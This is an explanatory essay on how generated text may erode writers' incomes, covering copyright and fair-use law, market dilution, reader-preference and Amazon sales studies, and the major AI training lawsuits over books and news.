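# How language models may undermine the livelihoods of writers

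## The 2021 warning and the copyright law behind it

Language models are computer programs that write text. Companies train them by adjusting a model's internal numbers on a very large body of text, including copyrighted books and articles, until the model predicts well which words come next. Anyone can then use the model to produce a story, a news report or a script for far less than a person would charge. Professional writers sell the same kinds of text to readers or employers. Substitution occurs when a buyer or employer takes generated text in place of a human writer's. The worry is that enough substitution will leave many writers unable to earn a living.

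Researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company for AI research, described this risk before chatbots came into wide use. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. "Undermining creative economies" is the third of four risks in the sixth area, which also covers environmental costs, job quality and unequal access to the technology. The entry is less than a page long, and the harm it describes differs from the one authors have since sued over, which is that AI companies copied their books without asking.

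### The argument of 2021

Weidinger and colleagues argued that someone could use a model to generate text that exploits an author's ideas or style, which would take a human imitator a long time. The text could differ enough from the author's work to avoid infringing copyright, yet be close enough that a reader who wanted that work would settle for it. One such text would hardly affect the author, but a model can produce any number of them. They wrote that at that scale, generated content might cannibalize "the market for human authored works". They expected the effect to be strongest for literature, news and music, and thought it might also reach scientific writing.

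The 2021 warning had some evidence that language models could imitate particular writers. A Reddit user had generated short stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and somebody else had used it to write poems in the style of Robert Frost and Maya Angelou. Google had a tool called Verse by Verse that helped people write poetry in the style of classic American poets. But none of these examples involved anyone buying an imitation. Pratchett's fans may well still want his own books, and a pastiche that amuses people on Reddit does not necessarily reduce his estate's sales.

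Because of that gap, Weidinger and colleagues labelled this risk "anticipated" rather than "observed". Somebody still had to establish how likely it was and under what circumstances it would become a significant concern. The label did not mean the risk was remote, since they had left out any risk that seemed to need capabilities several years away. But they also cautioned that harms in this area depend on commercial and economic conditions that nobody can forecast well. Researchers have since gathered sales data.

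Weidinger and colleagues explained how a text can be legal and still take sales from an existing work by comparing it to "patent-busting", in which an invention is similar enough to an older one to capture its market but distinct enough not to violate its patent. For example, a company might develop a drug that resembles a patented one and has the same effect on the body. The owner of the first patent loses, but more patients can get the treatment. They thought "copyright-busting" might similarly give more people access to educational or creative material, but they left open how the gains and losses would be distributed.

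The comparison to patent-busting is rather loose. Weidinger and colleagues cite Rimmer (2013) for the term, a chapter titled *Patent-busting* whose subtitle names the Public Patent Foundation, gene patents and the "Seed Wars". In common use, patent-busting means getting a patent struck down, not inventing around it. The deeper mismatch is that a rival who wants the same effect as a patented invention has to find another way to achieve it, whereas copyright never covered the idea of a novel. Lawmakers left ideas unprotected on purpose, so that later writers could use those of earlier ones. The possible "new loophole in copyright law" that Weidinger and colleagues described is therefore new only in how cheaply somebody can now use it.

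A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), came out at a conference in June 2022. It makes the same basic claim and keeps the risk's label, its examples and the patent comparison. It omits the sentence about cannibalizing the market and the remarks on scale, on the loophole and on the benefit to the public. Much of the later legal argument depends on the omitted step about scale. The shorter version also distinguishes this risk more clearly from the worry that a model will repeat copyrighted text verbatim.

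### What copyright covers

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work, above all to copy, distribute and adapt it. It protects expression, meaning the particular words and, in fiction, much of the detailed development of plot and character. Ideas, facts and styles remain free for anyone to use. An author who sues for infringement in the United States must show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of her work. A text with many changes still infringes if it is substantially similar to the protected parts, but not if it shares only a theme, mood or manner. The boundary is sometimes unclear, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) acknowledges that an imitation of style may sometimes copy protected elements too.

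Developers of language models make copies at each step of preparing training data, as they download works, convert them to other formats, filter them and store them. They copy the text again in batches while they train the model. The U.S. Copyright Office regards the copying that goes into a training dataset as clearly within the author's right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute the point. Whether the finished model also contains a copy varies from case to case. If it can produce a passage from a book nearly word for word without the user supplying that passage, the passage must be stored in some form in the model's numbers.

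Copying can also occur when a model generates text, but most generated text contains no protected expression from the training data, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, although users have obtained near-exact replicas of news stories. With retrieval, a system fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and uses them to write the answer. Retrieval also makes copies, and the answers are more likely to contain protected expression, for instance in a close summary that the user can read instead of the original.

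### Fair use

Copying without permission is not always unlawful. US law excuses some of it as fair use, a defense that the copier has to prove. Judges developed the doctrine, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a court must consider at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
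3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that portion is;
4. the effect that the copying has on the work's value or on its potential market.

Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. On purpose and character, judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of the original one. The nature of the work tends to favor novelists over, say, compilers of facts. Developers usually copy whole books, which counts against them on the amount used, but the U.S. Copyright Office thinks even this may be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, training requires that much text, and little of it reaches the public.

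The effect on the market matters most for writers' incomes. The Supreme Court has twice called it the single most important element of fair use, though its weight varies with the size of the harm and the strength of the other factors. The plainest harm is a lost sale, where a buyer gets the copy instead of the original. Judges also consider what would happen to the market if everyone were free to do what the defendant did.

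A writer can also lose a licensing fee. A training license is a contract that lets an AI company train on a rights holder's texts, usually for money, and a company that copies without one avoids paying. If every unpaid fee counted as a loss, authors would win every case, because any author could claim the fee the copier didn't pay. Courts therefore count only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Some courts also weigh the public benefit of the use against the author's loss.

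Copyright law also disregards some lost sales. In the Google Books case, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015, Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers short snippets from them. The judges accepted that someone who needed a single fact might find it in a snippet and never buy the book. As the U.S. Copyright Office notes, they set that loss aside because copyright does not cover facts. An AI company could argue that copyright does not cover style either, so a sale lost to another book in the same style should not count.

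### Three ways to lose money

Joan Pell, a hypothetical romance novelist, writes about widows and sailors in a Cornish port. Each new book sells 5,000 copies and earns her $3 a copy, or $15,000 in total.

An AI company downloads Pell's novels and trains a model on them without paying. Her sales are unchanged, but she has lost a fee if the company would otherwise have bought a license. Because the company made copies, it needs fair use or some other defense.

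Next, a reader asks the model for the opening chapters of the writer's latest book and gets them almost word for word. This verbatim reproduction probably infringes copyright, and if readers could easily get whole books this way, the copies would directly replace sales. Many companies use filters to prevent it, but how well they work is disputed.

Then a man who has never heard of Pell asks the model for a novel with a widow, a harbor and a slow courtship, told in brisk dialogue. The characters, plot and sentences are all new. He puts it on sale for a dollar, and 500 of Pell's readers buy it instead of her next book. She has lost $1,500 to this competition and has no claim against him, just as she would have none against a human novelist who had read all her books and then written one in the same style. Copyright does not by itself forbid such competition, and Weidinger and colleagues warned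 about the loss it causes.

If the company pays Pell for a training license, she gets some money, but the harbor novel is still on sale next to hers. A perfect filter against verbatim copying would not block that novel. Even removing her books from the training data might make little difference, because a model can learn the conventions of romance from thousands of other writers.

### Market dilution

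Pell cannot sue over the harbor novel, but she can sue over the copying in training, and in that case the court has to consider the effect on her market. The theory of market dilution treats human authors' losses from a mass of competing generated works as an effect of the copying that trained the model, even if none of those works copies any particular book. Suppose that 200 people each publish a generated romance about a Cornish port, and each takes ten sales from Pell. She loses 2,000 sales and $6,000, two fifths of her income from the book. No single seller has done her much harm, and none has infringed. Under the theory, she can still cite the whole $6,000 as harm from the company's copying of her novels.

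The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the theory in 2025, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It argued mainly from the text of the statute, which refers to the "effect" on the potential market without limiting the word to sales lost to copies. The Office also pointed to speed and scale, using romance novels as an example. If thousands of generated romance novels were on the market, the human-authored ones in the training data would probably sell less and be harder for readers to find. Where a platform pays creators from a shared pool of royalties, each additional work can also shrink everyone else's share.

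The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that courts disagree about how to judge this kind of harm. AI companies have objected from the start. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that a copier who merely enters the market for works of the same type does not cause the kind of substitution the fourth factor covers. Another company, Scenario, warned that a rule against competing with a whole class of works could amount to a ban on the technology.

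Sag (2026), a law professor, makes a different objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted in the litigation against OpenAI. He argues that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. If the model would have written much the same harbor novels without Pell's books, then copying her books caused almost none of her loss, though copying all romances together may have caused most of it. A defender of market dilution can reply that judges already ask what would happen if everybody copied in the same way, so they have no reason to look at her books alone. But judges developed that rule for copies that replaced one identifiable work, and it is not obvious that it extends to a whole genre.

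## Generated books and the sales of human authors

Market dilution happens only if readers accept generated books in place of human ones and enough of them do so to lower human authors' sales. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had no evidence of either. Researchers have since run blind tests of generated prose, and two teams have studied what happened on Amazon, where most self-published authors sell their books.

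### Imitating an author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran an experiment whose hypotheses and methods they registered in advance. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same assignment, which consisted of 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the excerpt.

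The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then compared a human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

When the models were only prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The general readers had no clear preference on style, and on quality they picked the AI excerpt 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

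The researchers also tried fine-tuning for 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data. After fine-tuning, both trained and general readers preferred the AI's excerpts. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that trained readers would choose the fine-tuned excerpt 58% of the time on quality and 74% on style, and general readers 70% and 80%.

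The published odds ratios make the preference for AI writing look much stronger than the win rates do. General readers judging quality preferred the AI's writing 70% of the time, or seven times out of ten, but the odds ratio is 5.42, which can be misread as a preference of more than five to one. The ratio is higher because it divides the AI's odds of winning (7/3) by the human writer's (3/7), which squares the AI's odds.

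A fine-tuned model imitated a famous novelist more convincingly than a talented graduate student did, but readers never had to choose between the model's writing and new work by the novelist. The result is therefore more worrying for lesser-known writers who sell familiar kinds of books than for famous novelists.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length at the human writers' rates. The $81 does not include the cost of turning the raw output into a coherent novel, which could be most of the total. Authors with less published work were no harder to imitate, within the range that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested.

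A companion report, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), describes interviews with the trained writers. Some lost confidence in their own taste when they learned that they had preferred the AI's writing.

### Newer models and longer texts

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest test is *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), which gave six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a sample of one person's product reviews and asked for more in the same style. According to software that measures stylistic similarity, most of the imitations were unconvincing. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample. A model given such a small sample is at a big disadvantage to one fine-tuned on an author's complete works, so this is weak evidence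 that the earlier result no longer holds.

Readers have trouble telling AI writing from human writing when nobody asks for a particular author's style. Blind raters in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found human and AI stories about equally good, and rated the AI stories higher on authenticity and elaboration. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz that compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But FlowingData (2026) pointed out that the quiz used short, isolated passages, which did not need to stay coherent for long.

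The same limit applies to the 450-word excerpts. A novel has to hold a reader for hundreds of pages, and there is little evidence from texts even a tenth as long. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 30 pages each. They preferred the human translations, although they struggled to identify the AI ones. The sample was small, and the study tested translation, which does not require inventing a plot.

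Models may differ most from people in invention. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared stories that a person and five models had written from the same prompts. Even after an edit had removed differences in style, software could tell human stories from AI stories by their narrative choices. The models' stories also resembled one another. That could be a disadvantage in literary fiction, but it may matter less in romance or crime, where many readers return for familiar plots.

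### When buyers know or suspect

None of these readers knew whether the text they judged was generated, and most people who shop on Amazon don't know either. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that Amazon requires authors to tell the company about generated text but does not tell customers. If readers would avoid books labelled as AI-generated, some of those books' sales depend on buyers not knowing.

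In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested whether an AI label lowers readers' ratings of fiction, using two 200-word stories written by Claude. They told some readers that a human had written the story, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a gap that could easily be chance among 254 people. Readers estimated that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write with the human label and about 6 with the AI label. Earlier experiments with other kinds of text and with paintings found that an AI label lowered trust or liking, so a small penalty for fiction is still plausible, although the participants in these experiments weren't deciding whether to buy a novel.

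Some Amazon customers already suspect that AI wrote the books they are reviewing. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analyzed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling nonfiction books. Only 4.4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book, but the rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Half the critical reviews of the most suspected book cited AI authorship, but its average rating was 4.1 stars, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would have no warning.

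### The surge in new books

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month. By late 2025 the number was over 300,000. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 titles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The share of titles with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022, reached 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

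Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely, to measure how much people used each book, and adjusted for how long the book had been available. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Most of this gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. Authors who debuted after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for returning authors, and among returning authors the less successful ones used it more. In comparisons of books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

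Authors who were active before 2023 have published more books since then. In the latest revision of their paper, which has "Usage" in place of "Quality" in its title, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output without AI stayed stable. That is good evidence against a mass exit of established writers, but it doesn't show what happened to their incomes. Joan Pell, the hypothetical romance novelist, could keep publishing at the same pace while earning less from each book.

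Readers gain something from the additional books. Economists measure this as consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The estimate fell sharply after the first version of the study:

- In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel thought that language models could eventually raise readers' surplus by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet checked individual books for AI text, and compared books from before and after the arrival of the models.
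- NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the work from the National Bureau of Economic Research, put the gain at 5% to 10%. With lower average quality and no additional books, readers would have lost 13%.
- The May revision used the AI detector to compare all the books of 2025 with only the human-written ones, and found a gain of 7%.
- The abstract of the latest revision gives no figure and calls the gain modest.

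The 7% gain also depends on how easily readers switch between books. Under other assumptions, the May revision gives a range of 3.2% to 9.8%. The gain is smallest if books are close substitutes, because a new book then mostly replaces one that the reader would have enjoyed almost as much. Human authors also lose the most sales in that case.

### Sales of self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, used actual sales records, which a major publisher supplied on condition that they stay private. Their random sample contains 14,419 genre novels published between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published, and excludes books with virtually no sales. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and classed the novel as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more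 than 25% of it. Pangram can flag human prose that AI has edited, so not all the novels in this class are entirely machine-written.

Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but earned only 11.3% of revenue around their release, while books with no AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 72.5%. Raising the cutoff for "substantial" from 25% to 50% lowers the AI books' share to 15% of titles and 7.1% of revenue. But these figures are averages over more than three years. Books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the copies sold each quarter in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut.

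The bestselling books with substantial AI text also share many unusual phrases with existing books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues looked for strings of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the top 50 books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the top 50 with none, and 19.1% in prize-winning novels. This overlap does not establish that a model copied any particular book, and human genre writers evidently reuse a lot of stock language too.

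Whether human authors lost money depends on their own revenue, and the study's most striking figures are misleading on this question. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling title therefore fell to about 46% of its initial level.

An average like this can fall without any AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book in it was new at first, but by 2026 most were not. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every later one. In the first quarter the average is $1,000. By the thirteenth, the first quarter of 2026, there are 1,300 novels. The 100 new ones earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $480,000. The average has therefore fallen to $446, or 45%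 of its starting level, even though each new novel still earns as much as one did in 2023.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues also made a better comparison, between books of the same age. They added up each book's revenue from preorders and its first 90 days on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Among books with no AI text, average revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genres. This average excludes older titles and AI novels, so poor sales of either cannot explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book rose 35%. AI text had reached that genre last and was least common there.

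This is the most direct evidence so far that generated books cost human authors money, and the kind that the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit over training, had found missing. But it is only a correlation. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and fell only afterwards. The study also compares averages across books rather than following the same authors over time. If many more people with no following began to publish novels they had written themselves, the average would fall even if every established author earned as much as before. And with only eight genres, the exception for fantasy could be due to a change in readers' tastes.

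Errors by the detector could also distort the comparison. It seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at Pangram, found that a later version of the detector flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully generated ones. Missed AI text is a bigger concern. In the style experiment, Pangram recognized 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If some self-publishers use fine-tuned models, their books count as human-written, and if those books sell badly, human authors appear to be doing worse than they are.

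Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales ranks where AI text was scarcest and about 63% where it was most common. I would expect some of this difference from any wave of successful newcomers, including human ones, because the number of top ranks is fixed.

 

The sales lead of human-written books was also 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which may make it easier for generated books to replace human-written ones there.

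### Where the two studies disagree

The Amazon studies cover different books and define an AI book differently.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | New ebooks in all 30 Amazon categories, 2020–2025 | Mostly self-published genre fiction, January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| AI book | Any AI text detected | More than 25% of the text flagged |
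| Measure of success | Customer ratings, adjusted for age | Copies sold and revenue |
| Share of AI books | More than half of 2025 releases | 20% of titles over the whole period |

These differences explain much of the gap in the last row. AI text is more common in nonfiction, such as travel and computing, than in romance, and the sales study left out books that hardly anyone bought. If it had counted every novel with any detected AI text, its share would have been 37%.

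The findings on human authors are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books drew about as many ratings in 2025 as before, whereas Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that they earned less. Lower prices probably don't explain the difference, because revenue across the sales panel grew faster than the number of copies sold, which means the average price per copy rose. More likely, self-published novelists in crowded genres have lost sales while human authors as a whole have held steady. The rating counts for recent books are also partly projected, because Reimers and Waldfogel had to estimate how many ratings each book would collect over six years.

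Neither study can identify readers who generate stories for themselves instead of buying them. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh examined such users in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) and concluded that some people, perhaps many, now do this. They thought that models' difficulty with long, immersive stories might protect conventional fiction for now. If the habit spreads, human authors could lose sales even if no generated books are put on sale.

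## Lawsuits and licenses over training on books and news

Most people who sell generated books don't infringe anyone's copyright, so authors and publishers have instead sued AI companies for copying their work to train models. These suits have so far led to one very large payment, which was for piracy rather than lost sales.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the downloaded and scanned copies in a permanent library and trained models on some of them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that downloading and keeping the pirated copies was not.

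The authors had argued that training would cause an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright law isn't meant to protect authors from such competition. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave anyone copies of their books, which made the training easier to defend.

The piracy claim was still due for trial. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so even the minimum for the roughly 482,000 books in the class action would have been more than $360 million. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a second judge gave final approval in July 2026, after Alsup retired, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

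The settlement comes to about $3,110 per title. Lawyers' fees of roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, reduce that to about $2,900 before administrative costs. For most books from trade and university presses, author and publisher split the money evenly unless their contract provides otherwise, so a typical novelist with a publisher would get about $1,450. Self-published authors who own all their rights keep the whole sum. But a book qualified only if it was registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time, and many self-published authors never register their books.

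The payment doesn't depend on lost sales, so a bestseller earns the same amount as a book that sold 40 copies. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought a secondhand copy of each book and scanned it. If the pirated files included one of Joan Pell's romances, she would get $1,450 once, but in the earlier example 200 generated novels cost her $6,000 on a single new book, and they could do the same to the next one. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors told NPR their own payments were small next to the continuing threat from AI companies.

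The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it did not get a license for future training.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same federal district, decided a similar case. Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that AI companies would generally have to pay for the books they train on, because market dilution would often defeat fair use. He expected famous authors to lose little, but he saw a danger to the typical romance or spy novel and to new writers whom readers might never notice.

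Kadrey and the other authors lost because they had barely raised this argument. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. But nobody had got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books, and Chhabria rejected the claim about license fees as circular. The plaintiffs offered no data on whether generated books had reduced their sales. The 2026 study of self-published novels might help a future plaintiff, although it did not measure the effect of any one company's model.

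The 13 authors got nothing for the training. But their lawsuit was not a class action, so the ruling does not stop other authors from suing Meta with better evidence.

Chhabria and Alsup disagree mainly about scale. Chhabria objected that teaching schoolchildren to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. The U.S. Copyright Office had already endorsed the theory of market dilution in a May 2025 report. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that a company goes beyond fair use when it copies vast numbers of works to produce content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. The Office issued the report in a prepublication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

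### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein, in Manhattan, now hears its case together with suits by Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the Daily News and its sister papers. He let the main claims go ahead in April 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI says the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, but that their own experts found only 6.3 million of them in the training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

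On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. The Authors Guild and other book authors filed a parallel motion that day. Stein had not ruled by early November.

OpenAI argues in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it used the publishers' articles to teach a model patterns of language and facts about the world, whereas the publishers wrote them for people to read. It also argues that old articles hardly compete with today's news. More than 95% of the Times articles in the suit came out before OpenAI existed.

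The publishers replied in October that chatbots also deliver news to readers, so the purpose is the same. They also say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalize (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). If Stein accepts that, OpenAI will find it harder to justify copying the articles.

The publishers also rely on market dilution. Using OpenAI's prices, they calculated that a million news-style articles of 500 words would cost about $6,800 to generate, or less than a cent each. Their example is Prism News, which they describe as a network of 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. These figures show that articles can be produced cheaply in large numbers, but not how many readers or advertisers the Times has lost as a result.

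The U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on September 1 in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The brief is only advisory, and Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes it as apparently the government's first in the suits over AI training. The department argues that training and output are separate uses, and that training alone shows the public nothing and so cannot replace anything. It adds that a book's sales lost to generated text that shares only its genre should not count, and it dismisses the Copyright Office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare".

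The department also notes that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, it argues, she would have owed him money for everything she later published. But dilution is a theory about volume, and Didion could write only as many books as one person can. The department's stronger point is that Chhabria himself acknowledged that this kind of harm had never decided a case. If courts separated training from output as the department does, neither the seller of a generated novel nor the company that trained the model would usually owe the human author anything.

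OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for passages copied verbatim from the publishers' articles and found 24, or one in about 830,000 conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 1,200. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages anyone found in these analyses were 29 and 43 words. In the authors' case, it says no more than 0.00007% of conversations repeat text from their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

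Experts for the publishers also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to repeat articles. According to OpenAI, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

The publishers dispute whether the sample is fair. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for failing to preserve other conversation logs, and to bar it from relying on the 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI in March to hand over 88 million older logs, from before it installed a filter against verbatim output. According to PPC Land, the two sides' opening expert reports identified only 68 alleged cases of verbatim copying in 108 million conversations, a total that presumably includes the older logs. Such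 copying therefore seems rare in the surviving logs, but the two sides still dispute what the missing ones contained.

A model's training data stops at some date, so in 2023 OpenAI added retrieval to ChatGPT. The system gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetches only the pages that look useful. OpenAI says over 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only Bing's snippets.

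OpenAI argues that ChatGPT takes only facts from these pages, and that under the Google Books ruling, sales lost because readers got the facts elsewhere do not count as copyright harm. Judge Stein must follow that ruling because it came from the appeals court above his. If he reads it as OpenAI does, a newspaper could lose readers to ChatGPT's answers and still have no claim, as long as the answers did not copy its wording.

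OpenAI's fallback argument is that the publishers had agreed to the copying. In March 2023 it announced that websites could block its browsing tool by adding two lines to robots.txt, a file listing the pages automated visitors should avoid. The Times waited nearly a year to add them. The publishers answer that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

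On October 29 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Wikimedia thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This position would protect current reporting, the part of news publishers' business most exposed to chatbots. It would do much less for novelists, since a model can write a romance without looking anything up.

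### The first appeals court ruling

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against an AI company in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The judges held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that the copying was not fair use.

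Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw, and it did not generate text, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* noted before the ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how the judges would treat a general-purpose chatbot, and courts in New York and California do not have to follow it.

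Advocates see broader implications in the Thomson Reuters v. ROSS ruling. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group, sees it as a threat to companies like OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling as a disservice to fair use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told Judge Stein its case is different. The ruling probably helps the publishers most where a chatbot answers a question a reader would otherwise have taken to a news site.

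### Visits to news sites

Avi Goldfarb, an economist OpenAI hired, studied individual users' browsing and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized this analysis but produced no measurement of their own. The publishers reply that the defendants have the burden of showing that they did no harm.

The publishers cite a ratio from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. By June 2025 OpenAI was fetching 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, and Google 18. This is weak evidence of lost readers, because the ratio also rises when a company fetches more pages.

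A randomized study of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above search results, found that they cut clicks to publishers' sites by 39.8%, as PPC Land reported. That is better evidence, but Google is not a defendant here. Goldfarb could also be right about ChatGPT, because someone who starts using it for homework or code may read as much news as before. A generated answer on a search page, by contrast, reaches people who were about to click on an article.

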